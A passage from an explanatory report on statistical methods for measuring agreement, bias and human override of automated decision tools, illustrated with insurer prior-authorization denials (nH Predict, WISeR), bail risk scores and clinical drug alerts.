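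One pair of experts may not be enough to set the baseline. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions by heart risk, and their kappas against one agreed standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. The choice of expert can also change the measured agreement. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) compared an AI judge with two human reviewers of the same 100 answers. The judge's kappa was 0.957 with the strict reviewer and 0.572 with the lenient one, who accepted twice as many answers. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same software look almost perfect or mediocre. It is safer to use several experts and publish the kappa for every pair.

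The formula above, Cohen's kappa, assumes that the same two judges see every case. If different experts read different cases, Fleiss' kappa is a better fit. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) explains this for a study that drew a new pair from twelve clinicians for each case.

### Whether disagreements lean towards denial

Kappa does not depend on who is harsher. If the panel had denied the 36 requests and the system the 12, it would still be 0.51. McNemar's test fills this gap by looking only at the 48 disagreements. If neither side were harsher, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and we would expect about 24 of each kind. The test statistic is

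(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 576 / 48 = 12.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.0005. A lean this strong would turn up about once in 2,000 audits if the system and the panel were equally inclined to deny.

An exact version based on coin-toss probabilities gives 0.0007. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, call exact methods overly conservative and favor either the simple formula or the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here mid-p also gives 0.0005. The choice matters more in small audits, and avoiding the simple formula is safer with fewer than about 25 disagreements.

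The p-value should be reported with the size of the gap between the two denial rates, because even a trivial gap is significant in a large enough dataset. The system denies 17 percent of requests and the panel 11 percent, a gap of 6 percentage points with a 95 percent interval from 2.7 to 9.3. The direction of disagreement also matters. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chatbots with physicians' decisions on 39,375 emergency patients, and McNemar's test was significant for every chatbot, so the direction was more informative. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa for hospital admissions, about 0.37, but DeepSeek's disagreements were much more skewed towards admitting patients the physicians had sent home. One version of GPT-5 more often missed admissions, which is probably the more dangerous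 mistake.

A lean towards denial does not show that the panel is right. The experts could be too generous under the coverage rules, or they could have information the system lacks. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) found the second problem when it compared three chatbots with a hospital team on 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms. Gemini and ChatGPT recommended treatment significantly more often than the team did (p = 0.0022 and 0.0153). The published agreement rates and kappas imply that the chatbot favoured treatment and the team did not in 16 of Gemini's 18 disagreements and 14 of ChatGPT's 17. In all ten cases where every chatbot advised treatment and the team chose to wait, the team knew something that was missing from the written summary, such as one patient's progressive dementia.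 McNemar's test would give the same p-value if the chatbots had been given all the team's information and judged it badly.

### Intervals for small proportions

The textbook interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable when the proportion is small. If only two of the 400 requests were of some rare kind, it would run from −0.2 to 1.2 percent, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

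(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95 percent Wilson interval for two cases in 400 is 0.1 to 1.8 percent. For the 12 requests that only the panel would deny, it is 1.7 to 5.2 percent, compared with 1.3 to 4.7 percent from the textbook formula. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval for those 12 requests is 1.6 to 5.2 percent. It tends to be slightly too wide, which some auditors may prefer when their findings could end up in court. Either the Wilson or the exact interval is fine as long as the auditor chooses before seeing the results.

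The Wilson interval for the overall disagreement rate of 12 percent is 9.2 to 15.6 percent. Like every calculation so far, it treats the 400 files as independent.

### Cases from the same reviewer or facility

They may not be. Suppose the 400 requests came from 20 nursing facilities, with 20 from each. One facility may write thin notes that the system tends to reject and the panel forgives, so its 20 files will produce similar disagreements. With m = 20 files per facility and a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between them, the correction introduced earlier gives

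1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

The 400 files carry about as much information as 205 independent ones (400 / 1.95). The disagreement rate is still 12 percent, but its confidence interval widens to about 8.2 to 17.2 percent. Dividing McNemar's statistic by 1.95 as a rough adjustment reduces it from 12.0 to 6.2 and raises the p-value from 0.0005 to about 0.013. An auditor could easily overlook a correlation of 0.05, but it makes the evidence that disagreements lean in one direction much weaker.

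Reading more files from the same facilities helps less than one might expect. Doubling the number of files per facility to 40 gives 800 files, but they are worth only about 271 independent ones. Taking the original 400 files from 40 facilities, ten from each, gives the equivalent of 276 with half the reading. Files judged by the same sign-off reviewer or panel member and repeated requests from one patient need the same correction.

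When clusters differ in size, it is usually easier to resample whole clusters by computer and see how much the results vary. Afrasyab did this because the sample's 50 chatbot answers came from only 33 prompts.

### Comparing contractors and groups of patients

Two contractors may have different disagreement rates only because they handle different requests. In another invented example, a panel reviews 1,000 cases from each.

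| | Routine requests | Complex requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Contractor B | 12 of 300 (4%) | 175 of 700 (25%) | 187 of 1,000 (18.7%) |

Contractor B disagrees with the panel less often than contractor A on both routine and complex requests, but its overall disagreement rate is almost twice as high because it receives a larger share of complex requests. To compare the two fairly, an auditor can apply each contractor's rates to the same mix of requests. Using the combined mix of 55 percent routine and 45 percent complex, the disagreement rate is 16.3 percent for A and 13.5 percent for B. The gap of 2.8 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so B's lower rate may be due to chance.

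With a dozen relevant characteristics, the groups become too small for this. Logistic regression can then estimate the difference between contractors while holding service, diagnosis, age and other characteristics constant. Afrasyab used it to test whether AI judges favor chatbots from their own company. GPT-5.5 accepted its own answers 16 percentage points more often than the other judges did. But it was also the most lenient judge overall, and once the regression accounted for that, the gap fell to about 10 points and was no longer statistically significant.

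Adjustment can also hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. If a system denies more requests from rural patients because their hospitals send shorter files, adjusting for file length could make the gap disappear, but those patients would still be denied more often. Adjusting for a complexity score that the system itself assigns would be wrong, since an error in the score could be causing the denials. For comparisons between groups of patients, I want to see the raw gap, the adjusted gap and the reason for each adjustment.

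### Many comparisons at once

The WISeR pilot has six companies, which makes 15 pairs. If all six performed equally well and an auditor tested each pair at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be far above 5 percent. If the 15 tests were independent, it would be 54 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 15, so a pair would need a p-value below 0.0033. Holm's method is slightly less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next by 14 and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant.

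*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* compared six chatbots, whose accuracy ranged from 80.67 to 94.00 percent. Their accuracy differed significantly in an overall test (p = 0.0032), but after Holm's adjustment, none of the 15 pairs did. Even the comparison between the best and worst chatbots had an adjusted p-value of 0.058. These results are compatible because there was good evidence that the six were not all equal, but not enough to identify a specific pair that differed.

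Strict corrections for multiple testing suit a public ranking, where a false accusation does harm, but they would miss many real problems if used to decide which of 200 facilities to inspect. Testing each facility at 5 percent without correction would flag about ten even if nothing were wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged facilities, for instance to 10 percent, and an inspector can then check each one. Under any method, the auditor should list the planned comparisons in advance, because nobody can correct for unreported tests.

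### Differences in days or hours

For partial overrides, the auditor should first plot the distribution of the differences. Suppose an agency reviews 100 people's home care, leaves 80 unchanged and cuts the other 20 by ten hours a week. The average cut is two hours a week, but nobody's care was cut by that amount.

When the differences are more evenly spread, a Bland–Altman plot is useful. It shows each case as a point, with the average of the two judgments on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. Three horizontal lines mark the mean difference, called the bias, and the limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of cases fall between the limits. The differences in the home-care example do not follow one. The limits there would be about −9.8 and +5.8 hours, although nobody gained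 any hours and a fifth of the group lost ten.

Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkillAudit*, used such a plot to compare an automated auditor with experts who scored 75 software packages for medical research from 0 to 100. The bias was only −1.4 points, but the limits of agreement were −29.0 and +26.2. A package needed a score of 85 to be ready for full release and was rejected below 60, so a gap that large could be the difference between full release and rejection. The experts also differed from each other by 13.8 points on average.

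Differences in days often grow with the length of the stay, so the points on the plot fan out to the right. In that case, it is better to analyze percentage differences than to draw one pair of limits for all patients. If a tool projects about 17 days for nearly every patient, it overestimates short stays and underestimates long ones, so the points fall along a steep downward slope even if the average difference is zero.

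### Non-significant results and complete counts

A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence of agreement. If the system alone denied 180 of the 400 requests and the panel alone denied another 180, McNemar's statistic would be zero and the p-value 1, although they disagreed on 90 percent of cases. A small audit can also fail to detect a real tendency to disagree in one direction. With six disagreements in one direction and two in the other, the ratio is 3 to 1, as in the main example, but the exact p-value is 0.29.

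In the aneurysm study, Narayan and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Claude and the hospital team favoured treatment. Their figures imply that Claude favoured treatment in 12 of the 19 disagreements. The Wilson interval for that share runs from 41 to 81 percent, so Claude could have had no lean or could have favoured treatment in four out of five disagreements.

To show that two judges agree closely enough, an auditor has to set a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies inside it. The usual equivalence test uses a 90 percent interval. Afrasyab tested whether the order of the answer options affected chatbots' scores on medical exam questions, but applied a margin of 5 percentage points only after the data were in. For GPT-5.5, McNemar's test found no significant effect (p = 0.125), but the interval extended beyond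 the margin, so the results did not show that the order made no difference.

It is a mistake to test a complete count as if it were a sample. In the inspector general's records for June 2024, Humana denied a slightly larger share of nursing-facility requests than UnitedHealth did. If the records are complete, Humana's rate was higher that month, whatever the p-value. Miscoded or missing records could still make the comparison wrong, but a confidence interval does not account for those errors.

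A test becomes relevant again if the question is whether Humana would also deny more in other months. The answer depends on how much each company's rate varies over time, which can't be measured from a single month of records. The margin of error shrinks gradually as a sample approaches a complete count. If the 400 audited files came from a list of 1,000, the auditor should multiply the margin by √(1 − 400/1,000), or about 0.77, because the panel has already read 40 percent of the cases.

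## Whether the automated output changed the decision

To find out whether a reviewer followed a tool or reached the same answers on her own, researchers compare her decisions with those in other cases, such as requests from earlier years, other states or a randomly chosen group. The comparison works only if those cases show what would have happened without the tool.

### UnitedHealthcare before and after automation

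The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained four years of figures on post-acute care, which patients receive in nursing facilities and specialized hospitals after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for this care in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. But its denial rate for all services together barely changed, from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022.

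The subcommittee also obtained denial rates from Humana and CVS.

| Requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nursing facility** | | | | |
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| **Rehabilitation hospital** | | | | |
| UnitedHealthcare | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Humana | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
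| CVS | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| **Long-term acute care hospital** | | | | |
| UnitedHealthcare | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare made several changes in the middle of this period. According to an internal agenda from March 2021, post-acute care for its Medicare Advantage members was "moving" to naviHealth. That month, a company committee heard a presentation on the "auto authorization model", the sorting tool that had increased denials in initial tests. The model took into account a service's existing denial rate, its potential for fraud and waste, and the labor that an automatic approval would save.

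In April, the committee approved another tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to evidence in a patient's file. Tests had shown that it cut six to ten minutes from a review. In May, the committee tentatively approved the auto authorization model, although members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates".

The model could have raised denials without affecting anyone's judgment, by sending staff more requests to examine. Suppose staff used to examine 300 of every 1,000 requests and deny 30. If the model sends them 400 and they deny 40, the overall denial rate rises from 3 to 4 percent, but staff still deny a tenth of the requests they examine. If they still examine 300 and now deny 40, the model has changed either how they judge requests or which ones they see. The company's explanation, that the tests found evidence the original reviewers had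 missed, fits this second case better.

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed the denial rate, which is doubtful because of the pandemic. Medicare relaxed some admission rules for these facilities from March 2020 to May 2023, and Humana suspended some of its own approval requirements. Part of the rise after 2020 may therefore be a return to normal. But UnitedHealthcare's rates had hardly fallen in 2020, and by 2022 they were far above their 2019 levels.

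A change in the mix of requests is not a good explanation either. Requests for the two kinds of hospital with the highest denial rates made up 16.4 percent of UnitedHealthcare's post-acute requests in 2019 and 16.7 percent in 2022. The subcommittee also found no sign that members' need for this care had decreased.

Comparing UnitedHealthcare with the other two insurers removes any change that affected all three equally. From 2020 to 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities rose by 8.5 percentage points, while Humana's rose by 1.8 and CVS's by 0.7. Subtracting either insurer's increase from UnitedHealthcare's leaves 6.7 or 7.8 points. For rehabilitation hospitals, the same subtraction reduces a rise of 29.6 points to about 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the three insurers' rates would have changed by the same amount without the new tools.

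Both rivals used such tools, however. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017. In April 2021, CVS introduced a program that used AI to reduce spending on nursing facilities, and within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. CVS's denial rate for nursing facilities rose by less than two percentage points the following year, but a program can save money by shortening stays, which would not affect the denial rate for admissions.

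The date when UnitedHealthcare's plans began using nH Predict is also uncertain. Their nursing-facility denial rate nearly tripled in 2020, before the announced move to naviHealth. If the tool arrived with that move, the timing suggests that something else was already raising the rate. But according to the Lokken court record, naviHealth was using nH Predict for UnitedHealth's plans from July 2019, which would put the increase after the tool's arrival. Monthly denial rates for each plan, with the date each adopted the tool, would make it easier to tell whether the tool contributed to the increase.

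Human instructions could also produce a large increase in denials. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by more than half between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which these hospitals were called a "high-cost intervention". The subcommittee's evidence did not show how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests.

UnitedHealthcare replied that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission, the decisions counted in these figures. If that is true, naviHealth's staff or procedures could still have raised denials. The subcommittee called the data troubling whether the denials came from predictive technology or human discretion. The figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare changed how it treated these requests, but much weaker evidence that an algorithm was responsible.

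### Service use in the WISeR states

Neprash and Barnett's study of the WISeR pilot, a research letter in *JAMA*, has a larger comparison group. According to HealthDay, they used records from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics to count traditional Medicare encounters by state and month. They then compared the change from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026 in the six pilot states with the change elsewhere.

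Relative to the other states, the pilot states had about 110 fewer monthly encounters for spinal steroid injections (a 15.0 percent reduction) and 56 fewer for the other targeted services (19.5 percent). The combined reduction is about 16 percent. The "about 20 percent" in some news reports applies only to the other targeted services.

As a placebo test, the researchers also examined procedures that Medicare had planned to include in the pilot but never did. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in these procedures. A shortage of doctors or a general fall in demand would probably have affected them too, so the result makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the decline.

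Some doubts remain about the comparison. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, says the pilot states had chronically high rates of the targeted procedures. Those rates might have fallen without the pilot, which the two years of earlier data could help to check. He also says the counts include patients outside Medicare, while HealthDay says they cover only traditional Medicare. If Levin-Scherz is right, the true effect on Medicare patients is probably larger than the measured one, because the pilot does not apply to the other patients.

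Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of the approval requirement and the AI, since the other states had neither. Prior authorization can reduce use substantially without AI. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) used the random assignment of some people to Medicare drug plans and found that requiring prior authorization reduced a drug's use by 26.9 percent. Of the patients whose treatment changed, half got a related drug and half got none. To isolate the effect of AI in WISeR, researchers would need states where people review the same requests without it.

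The fall in volume is also not an override rate. Suppose doctors in a pilot state would have given 1,000 injections in a month but give only 850. The missing 150 might break down like this:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| The doctor never filed a request | 60 |
| The request was still waiting | 40 |
| The patient went to another state | 10 |
| The contractor refused the request | 40 |

Volume has fallen by 15 percent. But even if every refusal followed the software's output, only 40 of the 930 requests, or 4.3 percent, would be overrides. If the numbers in the table were different, the same fall could come entirely from refusals or entirely from delays.

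KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports that the University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for injections earlier in the year. An Oklahoma farmer said he might go to Kansas for future treatments to avoid the approval process. If many patients traveled like this, volume would fall in the pilot states and rise elsewhere, so the comparison would exaggerate the loss of care.

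The decline in injections also shrank, from roughly 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, possibly because contractors had cleared a backlog, doctors had learned which documents to send, or reviewers had become more lenient. Ohio might help separate the AI's effect from that of the paperwork. If Innovaccer did approve every request there at first, the software's refusals could not have caused a decline during those weeks.

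### Stays that end on the predicted date

In their *Class Action Complaint* against Humana, Barrows and Hagood (2023) allege that the insurer worked with naviHealth to keep stays within 1 percent of the days that nH Predict projected, and that employees who deviated from the projections lost their jobs. The complaint takes the 1 percent target from an investigation by the health-news outlet STAT into UnitedHealth, which used the same tool. Steinbrook (2024), in *Outrage of the Month*, summarizes that investigation and notes that UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth dispute the allegations.

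JoAnne Barrows, one of the plaintiffs, was 86 when she broke her leg. Doctors told her to put no weight on it for six weeks, but Humana stopped paying for her rehabilitation after about two. Her account does not include the date nH Predict projected, so we can't tell from it whether the tool affected the decision. According to the complaint, Humana's employees refuse to give out the tool's reports because they consider them proprietary.

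With projections for many patients, an analyst could check whether too many stays end on the predicted date. The steps are:

1. For each patient, subtract the projected number of days from the number the insurer paid for.
2. Plot how many patients have each difference.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the patients whose stays ended well before or after the projected date, and extend it across the middle.
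4. Compare the curve with the actual number of stays that ended close to the projected date.

The curve is necessary because a tool that influences nobody will still sometimes be right. An accurate tool should produce a smooth hump around a difference of zero, and a target that staff apply to individual patients should add a spike at zero.

In an invented example, 180 of 1,000 stays end within a day of the prediction, compared with 90 expected from the curve. The excess is 90 stays, or 9 percent of the total. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 18. The choice of curve matters more, because another reasonable curve might give an expected count of 130 and an excess of only 50.

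The excess stays should also leave gaps elsewhere. Suppose the plot has 70 fewer stays than expected to the right of the spike and 20 fewer to the left. The 70 would probably have lasted longer without the tool, so they may be overrides. The 20 would have been shorter, so the tool may have lengthened them.

A placebo test would help show whether the curve is right. The analyst could calculate nH Predict's projections for patients of an insurer that never used it. If about 90 in 1,000 of those stays also end within a day of the projection, the spike at the first insurer is hard to explain without the tool. If 170 do, the tool is probably just predicting the length of stays accurately, not changing it. Patients in traditional Medicare would also be a useful comparison, because no private insurer decides when to end their coverage.

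Other rules can also cause spikes in discharges. Medicare patients start to owe a daily payment after 20 days in a nursing facility, so some leave then. If the tool often projects 20 days, it will seem to have caused these departures. The analyst should check whether discharges also spike on the projected day for patients with projections of 12, 17 or 25 days.

A spike in denials at the projected date would not show that the physician who denied coverage had looked at the projection. If care coordinators use the tool to schedule their reviews close to that date, denials will cluster around it even if the physician never sees the projection. The tool would have influenced when coverage ended, but not through the physician's judgment.

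But the absence of a spike would not disprove the alleged target. One percent of a 16.6-day projection is about four hours, and insurers count coverage in whole days, so the target is too precise to apply to each stay. It may have applied to the average across many patients. Staff could then meet it even if half the stays ran five days over the projection and the other half ended five days early.

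The press reports and the complaint's account of the target are evidence about what staff were told to do, but they don't measure when stays ended. In November 2023, 32 House Democrats suggested that Medicare compare the tools' "guidance" with insurers' coverage decisions. That comparison would require the tools' projection for each patient.

### Cases just above and below a cut-off

Many systems issue a warning or take an action when a score crosses a fixed cut-off. Requests that score just below and just above the cut-off may be almost identical, so a sudden jump in denials there is good evidence that the warning or action caused the extra denials. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

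Suppose an insurer's tool scores requests from 0 to 100 and warns the reviewer about any score of 70 or more. Reviewers deny 20 percent of requests that score from 68 to just under 70, and 32 percent of those from 70 to just under 72, a difference of 12 percentage points. If denials normally rise by one percentage point for each extra point of score, about two of those 12 percentage points would have appeared without the warning. The jump at the cut-off is therefore about 10 percentage points. With 400 requests in each group, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and it would be wider if the analyst also had to estimate how quickly denials normally rise with the score.

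The design assumes that nobody can push a request to one side of the cut-off on purpose. If doctors learn that mentioning a failed treatment lowers the score to 69, the requests below 70 will come disproportionately from doctors who know this. An unusually large number of scores just under 70 would be a warning sign. The analyst should also check that patients' ages and diagnoses do not change abruptly at the cut-off.

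Nothing else should change at a score of 70 either. If requests above 70 also go to a stricter team, the jump measures the combined effect of the warning and the team. If the system automatically approves everything below 70, as UnitedHealthcare's sorting model did for some requests, the jump shows the effect of sending a request to a person instead of approving it, but not whether seeing the score influenced that person.

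The result applies only to requests near the cut-off. A warning may change the reviewer's mind about a borderline request but have no effect on one with a score of 95, which she would have denied anyway.

### The Allegheny County fault

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores calls to its child-maltreatment hotline from 1 to 20. Call workers see the score when they decide whether the county should investigate a family. For some calls, a technical fault made the tool display the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores that the tool should have shown.

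The workers changed their behavior after the county introduced the tool, but they did not simply copy its scores. They were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

Some invented numbers show how such a fault can separate influence from coincidence.

| Correct score | Displayed score | Calls investigated |
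|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45% |
| 10 | 16 | 50% |
| 16 | 16 | 65% |

Workers would investigate 65 percent of the calls in the middle row if they followed only the display, and 45 percent if they ignored it. They actually investigate 50 percent, so the display accounts for 5 of the 20 points between the other two rows, or a quarter. The remaining difference comes from what workers learned from the call and the family's records.

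This calculation assumes that the fault was unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. If the fault mainly affected families with long histories in the county's records, the calls in the middle row might have been more worrying than other calls with a correct score of 10. An analyst would then need to compare families with similar histories.

Call workers could also notice when a score did not fit what the caller had told them. An insurer's reviewer usually has only the file, and the tool may have used the same file. The Allegheny result is therefore encouraging for cases where people have their own source of information, but it may not apply where they don't.

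### The Dane County bail trial

Randomizing which cases get the output requires fewer assumptions than any of these comparisons. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit.

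Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analyzed 1,891 cases and found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. The study could have missed a small effect. If judges set cash bail in about 30 percent of cases, the margin of error for the difference between cases with and without the score would be about 4 percentage points. The small overall effect could also reflect changes in opposite directions, such as harsher decisions for people with high scores and more lenient ones for people with low scores.

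Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or a large language model reduced accuracy.

Accuracy is hard to measure because of selective labels. If a judge sets cash bail, for example, nobody knows what the person would have done without it. Random assignment still allows a comparison of the two groups. The following results are invented and assume 1,000 people in each group.

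| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sets cash bail | 300 | 280 |
| Released without it and arrested again | 140 | 150 |

Let M be the number of people in each group who would be arrested again if released without cash bail. We don't know M, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Judges who saw the score set bail for M − 140 of these people, and judges who didn't see it set bail for M − 150. The score therefore led judges to set bail for 10 more people who would have been arrested again. But they set bail for 20 more people in total, so the other 10 would not have been arrested again. The score prevented 10 mistakes and caused 10 others, so judges were no more accurate overall.

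Researchers have run a similar trial in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to evaluate and improve the same assessment, with generative AI accounting for information in the written police statements that support an arrest. This information matters because judges can read it, but a score based on a few fixed facts cannot reflect it.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The bail trial tested a real tool, whose mistakes the researchers could not control. In some medical trials, researchers make some of the automated advice wrong to see whether clinicians follow it. This tests for automation bias more directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

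Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial with 44 physicians who had been trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, but one group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group, so the errors lowered scores despite the training. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

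In an earlier trial that did include unaided decisions, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time on their own. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, clinicians would be less accurate with AI than without it if more than about a fifth of its predictions were as misleading as the biased model's.

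These results make it plausible that an insurer's reviewers would sometimes follow wrong advice, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. A physician in a trial has no financial reason to prefer one diagnosis, while a reviewer's employer saves money when she denies care, so she may accept a recommendation to deny more readily than one to approve. If her employer also disciplines people who depart from the tool, as the Humana plaintiffs allege, she may follow advice that she knows is wrong. In that case she would be obeying her employer rather than showing automation bias, so training her to notice errors would not help much.

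Workload probably matters too, as the WISeR critics cited by TechTarget argue. Reviewers who handle hundreds of similar requests may get better at noticing a tool's mistakes, but only if they find out about those mistakes. Few patients appeal, so reviewers might never hear about most of them.

The best test would take place inside an insurer, with reviewers' usual workload and pay. The insurer could run its tool on every request but hide the output from the reviewer in a random half. In each half, it would count the requests that the tool recommended refusing and the reviewer denied. It would then subtract the count for the half with hidden output from the count for the other half, and divide by the number of requests in one half. The result is the causal override rate, provided that seeing a recommendation to refuse never makes a reviewer approve a request she would otherwise have denied.

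The same reviewer should not handle requests both with and without the tool's output. After months of seeing which requests the tool refuses, she may apply its standards even when the output is hidden, and the trial would then underestimate the tool's influence. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the output would reduce this problem, but the insurer would need more requests because decisions within a team tend to be alike. The insurer should also use new reviewers if possible, since experienced ones may already have learned to predict the output.

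## How often professionals overrule the system

A doctor who dismisses a drug warning both judges the case and makes the final decision, and so does a police officer who raises a computer's risk score. If only two answers are possible, every disagreement with the system ends with the professional following it or overruling it, so

professional-override share of disagreements = 1 − conditional override rate

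An officer who overrules the score in 30 percent of disagreements follows it in the other 70 percent. But an analyst can calculate these rates only if the officer recorded her own view before she saw the score. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell whether an officer who left a score alone agreed with it or disagreed and deferred.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors and ten trainee specialists diagnosed 100 eardrum images on their own. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images with an AI model's answer on the screen.

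The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. On the second reading, they adopted the model's diagnosis in 395 of these (79.2 percent), kept their own in 90 and chose a third in 14. One minus the conditional override rate is 20.8 percent, which includes the 14 readings in which the doctor chose a third diagnosis. The professors adopted the model's diagnosis in 66 percent of disagreements and the trainees in 82 percent, but three professors are too few to generalize from.

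With only the second readings, the researchers would have seen doctors depart from the model in at least 137 of 1,300 cases (10.5 percent), but they could not have told how many of the other cases were real agreements. In 33 of the 137, the doctor had first given the same correct diagnosis as the model and later changed it to a wrong one. Yi and colleagues think these changes were probably ordinary inconsistency between readings. By the same reasoning, doctors might have made some of the 395 switches without the model.

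### Drug alerts that doctors can dismiss

Hospital prescribing software automatically records a doctor's first judgment, because she enters an order before the software checks it. The software shows an alert if the order breaks one of its rules, such as a dose limit for patients with weak kidneys. Every alert is therefore a disagreement between the doctor and the software, although doctors who know the rules may avoid orders that would trigger one. Researchers in this field say a doctor "overrides" an alert when she dismisses it, which is a professional override in this report's terms.

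Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors dismissed between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. The share of dismissals that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. The range was 63.4 to 100 percent for allergy alerts and 0 to 95 percent for drug interaction alerts.

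Some of the variation probably comes from how researchers count. A log may show the alert and the order without stating whether the doctor heeded the alert, so someone has to write rules for deciding. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, used these rules in a Seoul emergency department:

| Type of alert | The doctor dismissed it if she |
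|---|---|
| Dose | did not adjust the dose or the number of days |
| Interaction between two drugs | ordered both drugs |
| Allergy, age, pregnancy and others | completed the order without changing it |

A doctor and a nurse checked samples of each type by hand, and the rules were correct 95 percent of the time. By this count, doctors dismissed 65,616 of 102,887 alerts, or 63.8 percent.

The rules can miss a doctor who cancels an order and enters it again an hour later. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, looked for such cases at the same hospital and counted an identical order within 48 hours as a dismissal. They reviewed 382 alerts, of which the log listed 200 as dismissed and 182 as heeded. After reading the patients' charts, they counted 355 dismissals, so doctors had dismissed at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as heeded.

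The share of dismissals was 92.9 percent, compared with 61.9 percent in the group's earlier study of logs alone. Better counting explains only part of the increase, because the researchers had chosen 20 alerts that doctors often dismissed, and the hospital had changed its drug database since the earlier study. A patient's condition can also change within 48 hours, so the second order may be a new decision.

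Postponed decisions are also hard to classify. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 59.6 percent. But in 650 of the 742, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Another 182 times, they asked for a reminder at the next visit, which the researchers counted separately. Counting those reminders as overrides would raise the rate to 74 percent, while excluding the 650 apparent postponements would lower it to about 7 percent.

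### Checking dismissals against patients' charts

Researchers read a sample of charts to find out whether doctors had good reasons for dismissing alerts. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied warnings about drugs for patients with weak kidneys in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Over three years, prescribers at 36 primary care practices dismissed 3,221 of 4,120 warnings, or 78.2 percent.

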